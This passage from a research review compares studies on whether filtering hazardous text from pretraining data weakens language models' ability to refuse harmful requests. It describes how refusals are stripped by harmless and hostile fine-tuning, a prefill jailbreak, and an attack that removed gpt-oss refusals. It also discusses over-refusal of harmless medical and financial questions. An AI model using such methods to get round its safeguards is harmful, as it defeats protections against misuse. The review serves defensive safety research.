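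After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same further training on conversations and on examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to see how well the refusals would last, because earlier researchers had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which they call the attack success rate.

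| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the math training |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Filtered only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

The filtered model did five points worse than the model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model without any experience of unsafe text "fails to learn how to respond" to it. The filtered model wasn't weaker in general, since it averaged 42.7 percent on nine standard benchmarks and the raw-data model averaged 42.8. The gap seems to have a more specific cause, though it could be partly luck because there were so few pretraining runs.

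The filter was also very broad. The team wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible and accepted that the filter would discard harmless documents too. One language model that the team tested but didn't choose gave a harm score of 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses because of a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The combination they chose was better but still flagged plenty of safe text. Training data limited to score-0 documents therefore excludes much ordinary discussion of crime, illness and war. Filters for one technical subject remove far less of this background.

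Adding rewritten text lowered the attack success rate the most, by 10.2 points from the filtered model's level. Adding refusals then lowered it by another 8.5 points, and adding moral education by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but that is true only in the sense that the model with everything added had the lowest rate. Because the steps were cumulative, moral education might have lowered the rate more if the team had added it first.

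The model trained on rewritten text also beat the raw-data model by 5.2 points, although the raw data covered the same subjects in their original form. The disturbing originals therefore weren't necessary, and explaining why something is harmful apparently helped more. For a weapon, the equivalent would be text that gives only concept-level knowledge, so the result is encouraging for developers who want to filter out operational detail and keep the model's ability to refuse.

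The same result may also have come from the model copying the caution in the rewritten documents, without needing their information about harm. Those documents contain warnings and have a careful tone, so they also give the model examples of how to behave. A version with neutral, factual rewrites would help to separate the two explanations, but the five versions of the data don't include one.

The 43.8 percent figure for the filtered-only model was measured after the math problems. Immediately after refusal training, before the math problems, Maini and colleagues found attack success rates near zero for both the raw-data model and the model with the full set of safety measures. They give no such figure for the filtered-only model, so it may have learned to refuse well and then forgotten more quickly, or it may never have learned properly. Critics of filtering usually have the second possibility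 in mind, but this experiment doesn't show which happened.

The attack success rate counts compliance, whether or not the answer would have helped anyone. It is close to the miss rate $m$ in the earlier formula $H=m\times u$, while $u$ could have differed between these models. With only 1.7 billion parameters, the models probably couldn't have given much expert help anyway.

The most successful version kept the harmful text and labeled it. The team inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a program could drop the continuations that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. This lowered the attack success rate after the math training to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when the team introduced the marker only during later fine-tuning. The result supports the view that lessons about harm last longer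 if a model learns them during pretraining, but it isn't evidence that the model needs the harmful text itself.

The team used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check whether the models had improved on these measures just by refusing more often. They reported no increase in over-refusal, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest trade-off.

### Propensities and precise knowledge

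These findings seemed to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtered models, never trained on biothreat text, were much harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore obtained models from Maini and colleagues and attacked them in several ways. Variants of a filtered model did not consistently withstand hostile fine-tuning better than the unfiltered models did, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing a series of examples of the unwanted behavior.

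The retest is evidence against trying to make a model harmless by filtering out harmful text in general. It gives less support to the claim that filtering makes refusals worse, because a filtered model that is "not consistently better" than an unfiltered one may be about equally good. Maini and colleagues found a stronger result, a five-point disadvantage for the filtered model.

O'Brien and colleagues explain why filtering worked in one case and not in the other by distinguishing propensities from knowledge. Propensities are tendencies in how a model behaves, and their examples are toxicity, attempting to comply with harmful requests, and following a particular set of principles. A model doesn't need precise information to display any of these. For example, it can insult someone with words it learned from inoffensive text. They use "knowledge" to mean exact scientific or engineering facts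 that come from a small part of the training data. If a filter removes that part, the model has little to reconstruct the facts from.

They suggest that a model may have to understand a bad propensity in order to resist it, as the other two teams believed, but that this doesn't apply to technical knowledge, which developers can filter out with lasting effect. They formed this hypothesis to fit existing results and present it as speculation.

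Some older results are consistent with the idea that models can produce toxic text without detailed training on it. The strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues applied to C4 removed nearly 40 percent of the text, but the model trained on the remainder still produced about half as much toxic output as one trained on the unfiltered text. Li and colleagues' clean model, which was trained without 4chan posts, scored 41.40 for toxicity.

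However, the experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't settle much. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, gave them no instruction training, and mostly tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Maini and colleagues used smaller models, trained them to refuse, and counted how often they complied. Any of these differences might account for part of the contrast that O'Brien and colleagues attribute to the subject matter.

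The boundary between the two categories is also sometimes unclear. Writing a convincing scam email takes both a willingness to deceive and some knowledge of how banks communicate. Hacking skill is knowledge, but it doesn't come from a small set of documents. The hypothesis would be more useful if it predicted the outcome in these mixed cases.

Even if the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues is right, it doesn't fully answer the critics. O'Brien and colleagues class attempted compliance as a propensity, so their hypothesis allows that a filtered model might be quite willing to answer a dangerous question. Their only remaining reply is the earlier one, that a model unable to help need not refuse. This leaves open whether a model trained without technical text about nerve agents would recognize a request to make one.

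A direct test would compare four models of the same size, pretrained on different versions of the same body of text. One would train on all of it, one on everything except technical text about a chosen hazard, one on everything except hateful and generally harmful text, and one on what remains after removing both. All four would then get the same refusal training. The researchers would measure how often each model complied with dangerous requests and, separately, how useful its answers were, both before and after hostile fine-tuning.

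If the hypothesis is right, removing the technical text should make the model's answers less useful, and they should stay that way through extensive fine-tuning. Removing the hateful text should not improve behavior for as long. If the technical facts came back as quickly as the rudeness did, O'Brien and colleagues would be wrong about the difference between the two kinds of text. If the model without the technical text complied with more requests about the hazard, the critics would be right that removing the text weakens recognition, even if the model's answers were poor.

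Researchers could also adapt Maini and colleagues' rewriting method by replacing each technical document about the hazard with a short text that gives only concept-level knowledge. They could write one set in a neutral tone and another with explicit warnings. If a model trained on the neutral set refused reliably and still failed tests of technical knowledge, concept-level knowledge would be enough for refusal, at least for requests that name the substance.

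Rathi and Radford have already run part of the four-model experiment. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions.

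## Experiments that removed technical knowledge and then trained refusal

Rathi and Radford ran this test on their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. They pretrained four versions on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The baseline trained on everything, and the other three each used one of document filtering, loss masking or token removal. The filters targeted clinical information, human physiology, virology, immunology and similar subjects. The definition of medicine excluded public health, epidemiology, psychology and childcare, so even the most heavily filtered model had probably trained on some text about illness.

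Token removal eliminated far more medical knowledge than document filtering did. The token-removal model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, while the document-filtered model did about as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth.

### Training the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford trained all four models on 460,000 general conversations, and then trained them to refuse medical questions. For the refusal training, they paired one-sentence refusals with prompts from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people often type into search engines, such as "Can lung cancer be cured?" They also included general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with ordinary answers, after removing anything medical. They describe the two sets as similar in syntax, which makes it harder for a model to decide when to refuse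 from phrasing alone.

The researchers then gave the models new prompts from both sets and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which answers were refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds. In a variant, the models learned to output a single special token instead of a written refusal.

| Pretraining data | Written refusals, health questions | Written refusals, general prompts | Special token, health questions |
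|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the baseline's rate | No notable increase | Well above the baseline |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase | About the same as the baseline |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for general prompts | Almost as high as for health questions | Slightly below the baseline |

On the simplest reading, the critics' prediction was wrong. The model with the least medical knowledge was the best at learning to refuse medical questions, and it learned this without refusing everything.

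If the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the baseline, the baseline refused at most about half of the questions, even though it had the most medical knowledge of the four models and had just gone through the same refusal training. A developer would not release a model that unreliable. The experiment therefore measures how readily each model learns to refuse from a modest amount of training. More training might have brought several of them close to 100 percent refusal and erased the differences.

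A useful score for each model is the gap between its two refusal rates,

$$J=r_{\text{health}}-r_{\text{general}},$$

which is 1 for a model that refuses every health question and no others, and 0 for a model that takes no account of the subject. The baseline's $J$ was at most about 0.5. The document-filtered model's was close to 0 for written refusals, which is worrying because the O'Brien pipeline and Anthropic's research pipeline both filter whole documents.

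The special-token variant makes that result less worrying, because there the document-filtered model refused few general prompts and came close to the baseline on health questions. The model could evidently tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so something about written refusals must have caused the trouble. The cause may be that a written refusal begins with words that also begin many ordinary answers, while the special token appears nowhere else, but nobody has tested this.

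The variant also makes it unlikely that errors by the judge explain the token-removal result, since a program can check for the token. Chance is harder to rule out because the three seeds varied the refusal training but not the pretraining, so they can't show how much the results would change if Rathi and Radford pretrained the same four models again.

### Medical text inside the models

To test whether the filtered models still recognized medical content, Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict whether each token was medical, using about 2 million labeled tokens. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the baseline. Token filtering made a clearer difference in small models, but the gap closed as the models got larger.

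The models with the most accurate probes did not refuse best, as they should have if recognition were what limited refusal. The baseline separated medical text at least as well as the token-removal model did, but refused about half as many health questions. The document-filtered model did nearly as well as the baseline on the probe, yet its written refusals hardly depended on the subject. Having information about the subject in its activations was not enough to make a model refuse on that basis.

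The probes may not have measured recognition, because a probe trained on 2 million labeled tokens can partly memorize which words are medical, even if the words meant nothing to the model. Testing the probe on medical words absent from its training data would help rule this out. However, a probe that had memorized a word list should also be able to tell one medical specialty from another, and the probes had trouble doing that in the token-filtered models.

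### Why the most ignorant model refused most

Rathi and Radford's explanation, that the filtered model only has to separate trained tokens from untrained ones, makes sense given how a model processes text. It starts to process each token from an embedding, a list of numbers that is random at first and becomes useful as the token turns up in training. If the filter catches a word every time, the model never receives it as input, and the later layers never learn to do anything sensible with it. Refusal training then has an easy job, because it only has to connect this odd kind of input with a refusal. (Most technical words consist of several tokens that also occur in other words, so often it's the combination that is unfamiliar.)

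This account also fits the earlier experiments on toxicity, where filtering made recognition worse. Insults mostly consist of words that a model has processed in other contexts, so they don't look unfamiliar.

Neither the loss-masking model nor the token-removal model learned to predict medical words. If that were what made medical questions stand out, the two models should have refused about equally often, but the loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the baseline. It had still received medical words as context, so the effect seems to depend on whether those words were ever part of the input.

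Document filtering leaves many of those words in the input. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labeled 18 percent of the documents as medical, but according to their token classifier, only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. Even if every one of those documents stayed in the training data, they would make up just

$$\frac{23}{82}\approx 28\%$$

of what the document filter kept. At least 72 percent of the remaining documents therefore contained some medical text. The document-filtered model may have had the worst of both worlds, with too much exposure for medicine to look strange and too little for a clear concept of it.

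Another explanation is that the token-removal model was easier to train to refuse because it had no good answer to give. The baseline's knowledge and chat training both gave it a strong tendency to answer medical questions, which refusal training had to overcome. This would explain why the baseline still answered at least half of the questions even though it recognized medical text so well.

An experiment with two missing subjects could distinguish these explanations. Suppose researchers removed medicine and law from the pretraining data, then trained the model to refuse only medical questions. If the model had learned to refuse unfamiliar text, it would refuse legal questions too. If it had learned to refuse medical questions and merely lacked competing answers to them, it would try to answer the legal questions, though poorly. The general prompts in the published experiment can't settle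 this because they came from subjects the model had trained on.

A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar would probably also decline harmless questions about an obscure village or a product launched last month. This over-refusal would become more common as its refusal training became more effective.

### Refusing a whole field

If a model only separates familiar from unfamiliar text, it should barely distinguish between topics within the missing field. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and infectious disease from medRxiv, a website for medical preprints. Probes could tell either specialty from non-medical text about equally well in all the models. But they were substantially less accurate at telling the two specialties apart in models trained with token filtering than in the baseline.

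The paper's conclusion that filtering rules out finer control over several missing subjects is a little too broad for the data. The document-filtered model separated the specialties about as well as the baseline did, so only token filtering caused the loss of detail. That loss was also measured in models with just 61 million parameters, about one-thirtieth the size of those in the refusal test. The gap in recognizing medicine as a whole closed with scale, and the gap in distinguishing specialties might close as well.

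Still, the comparison partly supports the critics. Token filtering removed far more knowledge than document filtering, but only token filtering made the model worse at drawing distinctions within the field. A developer might have to choose between a model with almost no knowledge of a hazard and one that can distinguish its dangerous parts from its safe parts.

HealthSearchQA includes the question "How do adults usually get botulism?" The toxin that causes botulism is also a potential weapon. A model that has learned to refuse all medical questions would refuse this one as well as a question about producing the toxin. Refusing the first question does little harm if the filter removed everything about botulism, because the model could not give a useful answer.

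There are still drawbacks. A frightened parent asking about botulism gets a refusal, whereas a model with concept-level knowledge could at least have said that botulism is an emergency. A company that monitors refusals for signs of misuse would also learn less from them, because frightened parents would trigger as many refusals as poisoners would.

The bigger problem comes when users supply documents. A filtered model can then help both a parent with a page from a public health agency and a poisoner with a paper on producing the toxin. The developer would want the model to help the parent and refuse the poisoner, but a model that has only learned to refuse the whole field would either refuse both or help both.

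### How far the result carries

The health questions in the test were short and plainly worded, and most named a condition. They came from the same collection as the questions used in refusal training. A model could therefore do well by learning what consumer health questions look like, even if it could not recognize a case history from a medical exam, let alone a deliberately disguised request.

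Medical questions don't always contain medical terms. A man who writes that his father can't lift one arm and is mumbling is describing a likely stroke in everyday words. An unfiltered model would recognize the stroke, but a token-removal model might treat the message as ordinary family news. The message would then lack the unfamiliarity that makes refusal easy. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of the filtered models wrote about low temperatures, apparently because it had learned "cold" only as a word for weather.

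Medicine may also be an unusually easy subject for this kind of refusal because it has a large specialized vocabulary. Virology does too, but hacking shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary programming. If the explanation based on unfamiliar tokens is right, training a filtered model to refuse questions should be easy for virology and hard for hacking.

The small size of the models could bias the result in either direction. Larger models recognized the missing field better, which should help them refuse. But they also learn more from each passing mention that a filter misses, so the subject might be more familiar to them.

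Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse only requests about the missing subject. A company would train its model to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and it would have filtered the data for only a few of them. The model could then learn what harmful requests have in common from subjects it knows well, which might help it refuse requests about the filtered ones. Orgad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models treat different harms alike. When they disabled the parameters that mattered most for writing malware, the models also produced much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. But this result concerns how models produce harmful answers, and it doesn't show that a refusal learned on malware would carry over to a poison the model has never encountered.

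In the same study, the altered models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, which is a reason for caution about broad refusals. Orgad and colleagues think this happened because models also learn to refuse some financial questions, so interfering with one part of the mechanism affected related subjects.

### Refusal after unlearning

No one seems to have published a replication of the refusal experiment as of October 2026. Researchers who want a model to both lack the knowledge and refuse have mostly started with a model that already has the knowledge, then tried to remove it and train refusal together.

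Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, worked with models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on profiles of invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, and then tried to make the models forget 5 percent of the profiles. They argue that the usual methods achieve either forgetting or refusal, but not both. After training that suppresses the right answer, the model makes one up, and after training that teaches refusal, the answer remains in the parameters and a multiple-choice question can still elicit it.

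Their own method trains the two things separately. The first part lowers the probability of only the words that contain the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood." The second part trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been prompted to admit that the information is unavailable. Because the copy sometimes starts to give the answer anyway, the answer's tokens are first removed from what the model imitates.

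In the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people it was trained to forget fell from 49.17 to 1.67 percent, while accuracy on the remaining people rose from 42.20 to 43.97 percent. The model also learned to say that it lacked information about the forgotten people, and its written answers about the others stayed as good as before. It could still recognize whom a question was about after losing much of its access to the facts. This is close to the case of a model that knows only the name "tarvelin" and refuses every question that contains it.

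However, 1.67 percent is far below what guessing would give. Either the model gave no answer, or it had learned to avoid the right one, which requires some trace of the knowledge. Chen, Wen and colleagues themselves say that a model that always ranks the right answer last hasn't properly forgotten it. Forgetting was also uneven in the 8-billion-parameter version, where accuracy fell to 5.00 percent on the original questions but only to 40.00 percent on a separate test set. The model's refusals may therefore depend on knowledge it still has, so they are weak evidence about a model that never had it.

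*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests how far refusals spread to neighboring subjects. A model was trained to respond "No idea" to questions about a few historical topics, and then answered 400 questions on closely related subjects, each in ten wordings. Only 3.4 percent of the 4,000 answers resembled refusals, and none was exactly "No idea", so the training did not make the model refuse the whole field.

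The rate was 0.5 percent for questions about space missions and 9.0 percent for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. The model had learned about the neighboring subjects in pretraining and kept that knowledge, which presumably helped it find the boundary. A filtered model would have to find the same boundary without any knowledge of what lies on one side of it.

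*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations along a direction associated with refusal whenever the forgotten subject comes up. Unlike the method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, it doesn't train the model toward a particular answer. The resulting model also refused harmless general instructions.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that many earlier methods produce incoherent text when a prompt concerns the forgotten subject. Its own method trains the model to refuse even after it has begun to give its old answer. During training, the program inserts the opening of that answer, cut off at a random point, and rewards the model for switching to a refusal. This guards against a common jailbreak in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer. The same training would be harder to set up for a model that never learned the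 subject, because it has no old answer to interrupt and the developer would have to supply dangerous text to build the examples.

### Models with removable knowledge

Some newer methods keep the hazardous text in pretraining but direct what the model learns from it into parameters that the developer can later switch off. This could allow a much cleaner test of whether a model needs knowledge of a hazard to refuse requests about it.

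In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with some of its attention heads and neurons reserved for biology. Articles about biology could change only the reserved parameters, which the team set to zero after training. The resulting model had about as little knowledge of biology as a model trained on filtered data. Restoring its performance on biology to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained with the stricter of two data filters. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, took 13 million.

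Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each layer adds up the output of a core and of whichever modules are on,

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is a module and $m_i$ is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. The core, $E_1$, is always on. A company could then run one model with the virology module for approved laboratories and without it for everyone else. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

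Both teams measured the missing knowledge by how well the models predicted text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge out of an already trained model into removable parts, uses accuracy on WMDP. Neither measure shows whether a model would refuse. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how their modules would interact with later training on instructions or human feedback, which might strengthen or weaken the separation.

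A model with its virology knowledge in a separate module would let researchers compare the same network with and without that knowledge. They could train the model to refuse dangerous virology requests with the module on but frozen, so that training changed only the core. Then they could switch the module off and ask the same questions. Because every other parameter would be identical, any drop in refusals would come from the missing module. They could also train the model with the module off, which is closer to what happens to a filtered model, and test whether it refused as reliably.

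In the main experiments of Roland and colleagues, half of the training batches on a restricted subject also updated the core. Even with its virology module off, the model has therefore been trained on a good deal of virology. It should learn to refuse more slowly than a model trained on filtered data if unfamiliarity makes refusal easy, but the leftover exposure should help if refusal depends on concept-level knowledge.

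An experiment with the same four modules could test whether vocabulary matters. Lisp code, with its nested parentheses, looks unlike almost any other text, while cybersecurity papers share most of their words with the rest of computing. If a model with both modules off relies on unfamiliar text, it should learn to refuse Lisp questions more easily than cybersecurity questions. Learning to refuse both equally well would count against the explanation that Rathi and Radford favor.

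## Models pretrained without biothreat text

The dispute is about weapons, although medicine and the Cod Wars are safe subjects for experiments. O'Brien and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, pretrained models without text on weapons or closely related subjects. Both teams measured how much the models knew, but not whether they would refuse a request. OpenAI tested refusals in its filtered gpt-oss models, but it had no unfiltered version to compare them with.

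### How much biology the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialist material. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. The weak filter also used the classifier, but only in the second stage.

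The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, which uses the stricter set of 868 questions, the prompt lists all four options. In the cloze version, which has 1,076 questions, the prompt leaves the options out, and the team checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. The model can't compare the options this way, so there is less room for clever guessing. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects.

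| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

On the cloze version the strongly filtered model did no better than the 25 percent expected from blind guessing. On the multiple-choice version, however, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing:

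$$\frac{35.37-25}{42.97-25}\approx 0.58.$$

Picking the right answer from a list takes less knowledge than recalling it, so part of this margin may come from concept-level knowledge that the models gained from passing mentions the filter missed. It may also come from test-taking tricks. One attack on the models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

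The team trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, far below the score of Meta's Muse Spark. The experiment therefore compares a model with limited biothreat knowledge to one with even less. The gap between a current commercial model and a thoroughly filtered version of it could be much wider.

O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning because their tests didn't require a chatbot, and they list this as a limitation. None of these models had learned to decline anything, so the study gives no refusal rates for them. A model that scored near chance picked wrong answers about three-quarters of the time rather than refusing. The only refusal-trained models the team tested came from Maini and colleagues, whose filter targeted harmful text in general.

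O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models still knew less about biothreats after they were fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, which took about 17 hours on two specialized processors. The models improved but remained noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve their biothreat scores at all. Trained refusals can be much less durable, since Maini and colleagues weakened their models' refusals by fine-tuning on harmless grade-school math. A business that adapts a filtered open-weight model for its own purposes would probably weaken some of its refusals without giving it the missing biothreat knowledge.

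O'Brien and colleagues also tried, with less success, to teach the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, which in one version were subtle enough that a layperson wouldn't notice, and mixed the rewritten papers into the second stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions, even though false statements shouldn't teach correct facts. The team guesses that the biology-like text familiarized the models with the concepts, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the tests. A developer who adds concept-level text to help a model recognize hazards might likewise see a higher WMDP-Bio score that doesn't reflect any operational knowledge.

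### Putting the missing text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues built an open-book test to find out whether a filtered model could use information it had never learned. They took the abstracts of 1,000 threat-related papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They gave every model the questions twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt.

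The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone. With the abstracts, they scored slightly below the unfiltered model, perhaps because that model could combine the abstract with what it already knew. This is basically an easy reading test. It shows that not having learned about a subject is little obstacle to understanding a short text about it, but not that a filtered model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

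The test didn't give the models a chance to refuse, so it doesn't show whether they could have recognized the abstracts as hazardous. Supplying a document might make recognition easier, because an abstract about a dangerous virus usually mentions that the virus causes disease, and a model that can extract an answer from the text can presumably extract that too. The user would then supply concept-level knowledge along with the operational detail. A careful attacker could delete the revealing sentences, but one who doesn't understand the paper may not know which ones they are.

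O'Brien and colleagues point out that this ability could be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers for approved researchers and withhold the library from everyone else. Access would then depend on who the user is, and the model wouldn't have to recognize hazardous requests. But this works only against people who can't get the papers themselves.

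### Circuit breaking on a filtered model

One safeguard did stop the models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. The training program runs two sets of text through the model, one harmful and one harmless, and compares the activations $h'$ of the model in training with the activations $h$ of the original. It adjusts small add-on matrices, in this case at six of the model's layers, until

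$$h'\approx h \ \text{ on harmless text},\qquad h'\cdot h\approx 0 \ \text{ on harmful text}.$$

On harmful text, the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, so the later layers can make little use of them. When asked about the subject, the model gives a confused, wrong answer, whereas after refusal training it would decline.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to both filtered and unfiltered models. Both then did badly on the open-book test, even though it supplied the answer, while their general abilities declined only slightly. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

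The result for filtered models bears directly on the critics' argument because these models scrambled biothreat text selectively after seeing very little about the subject in pretraining. They could do this only if something in them distinguished that text from other text, so a model evidently doesn't need thorough training on a hazard to recognize it. The distinction may have been fairly easy to learn, because the filtered models had trained on plenty of ordinary science and would have had some way of representing viruses, genes and experiments in general.

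But circuit breaking taught these models what biothreat text looks like, so they were no longer strictly ignorant. The effect depended on showing them hazardous material after pretraining. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim, that a short course of training on hazardous text can make up for its absence from pretraining, which would still be useful to a developer. The training objective rewards the model for processing the hazardous text differently, not for predicting it, so in principle the model can learn to detect the subject without learning much of its content. Consistent with this, the filtered models scored about as low on biothreat knowledge after circuit breaking as before.

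It is also unclear whether the detection would extend beyond the material used in training. The open-book questions came from a collection of papers that researchers commonly use to train such safeguards. If O'Brien and colleagues also used it for circuit breaking, they tested the models on familiar material. To check, researchers could train the circuit breaker on five of WMDP-Bio's six topics, which include viral vectors and the history of bioterrorism, and give the model open-book questions on the sixth. If the model still produced scrambled text, it would have learned something about biological threats in general. Correct answers would mean it had learned to detect only the five training topics, and a developer would have to supply examples of every hazard.

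A more basic problem for open-weight models is that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, though it left the filtered models' ignorance of biothreats intact. The ability to detect the subject was easy to add after pretraining, but removing it was about as easy.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models at Anthropic, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data. At a model size they describe only as medium, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They report this as a 33 percent reduction, which is correct if one counts only the part of the score above guessing:

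$$\frac{(33.7-25)-(30.8-25)}{33.7-25}=\frac{8.7-5.8}{8.7}\approx 33\%.$$

The score itself fell by 2.9 points. Each score has an uncertainty of ±0.4, and if those figures are standard errors, the relative reduction could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent. The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the measured knowledge, although the unfiltered model had little to begin with. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the lead over guessing on their multiple-choice test, but the two teams used different questions and models.

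Chen and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge, science and math with multiple-choice questions, and prose and code by how well the models predicted text, but they didn't measure refusal. They report no significant loss in any of the harmless areas at the threshold they chose.

Their filter may have left different material in the training data than O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist did. It used a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether a document contained harmful information, so it could in principle discard a synthesis route but keep a newspaper article about a nerve agent attack, which would preserve concept-level knowledge. However, the team also tried flagging documents dense with the names of dangerous substances and organisms, and adding this to the classifier brought no consistent benefit. They think the classifier may already have caught much of that material, in which case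 it was also removing documents full of names. Nobody tested the filtered models' general knowledge of the hazards, though a few dozen simple questions, such as whether sarin is a poison or a fertilizer, would have been enough.

### A released model with both safeguards

OpenAI combined data filtering with refusal training for its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI then tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The paper also reports that, besides using the filters from GPT-4o on the training data, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

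The most relevant test is a set of long-form questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covering every stage of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. The released gpt-oss models score about zero because they always refuse, according to Wallace and colleagues. Filtering the pretraining data therefore didn't prevent OpenAI from teaching the models to refuse explicit questions about biological weapons.

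gpt-oss has knowledge of the subject, so this is not strong evidence against the critics. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers of the desired kind, to train a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. After more training on biology and web browsing, it outscored the human experts on the Gryphon questions. Some of its answers may have come from pages it found online, so the score isn't an exact measure of how much knowledge its parameters contained. Still, the result sets gpt-oss apart from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which fell short of a mediocre unfiltered model even after fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens.

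The other refusal results are less informative. In its model card, OpenAI gives the share of answers that were "not unsafe" in categories such as hate, self-harm and violent crime. On requests for help with violent crime, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.000 on an older, easy test and 0.817 on a harder one with longer conversations. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.845 on the harder test and GPT-4o scored 0.633. Neither test has a separate category for biological weapons. The measure also gives credit for any answer that isn't harmful, so it doesn't distinguish a filtered model that refuses from one that tries to help but gives a useless reply.

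Refusals in gpt-oss also seem to depend on what OpenAI wanted the models to refuse. Wallace and colleagues found substantial refusal on the Gryphon questions but not on their other biology tests, most of which are harmless questions about laboratory work. The original model never refused their hacking puzzles, which was not a failure because such puzzles are a normal part of security training. Comparing refusal rates across subjects would therefore show that gpt-oss refused most in the area where OpenAI had filtered most, but this pattern has more to do with OpenAI's policies than with what the model knows.

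Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of reducing the biology data. They compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, which does about equally well on general tests but was trained without that reduction. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

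That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject, because a fact that appears in forty papers still appears in about twenty. The comparison tested the halving, so it provides little evidence about the filters from GPT-4o, which targeted the hazardous documents themselves. Wallace and colleagues mention elsewhere that putting those documents back might make the model more capable, but they didn't test this or compare how well the two models refused.

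Isolating the effect of the filters would require a second gpt-oss, pretrained on unfiltered data and given the same refusal training. Pretraining the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, so it's understandable that OpenAI didn't pretrain it twice, but the smaller model took just over a tenth of that.

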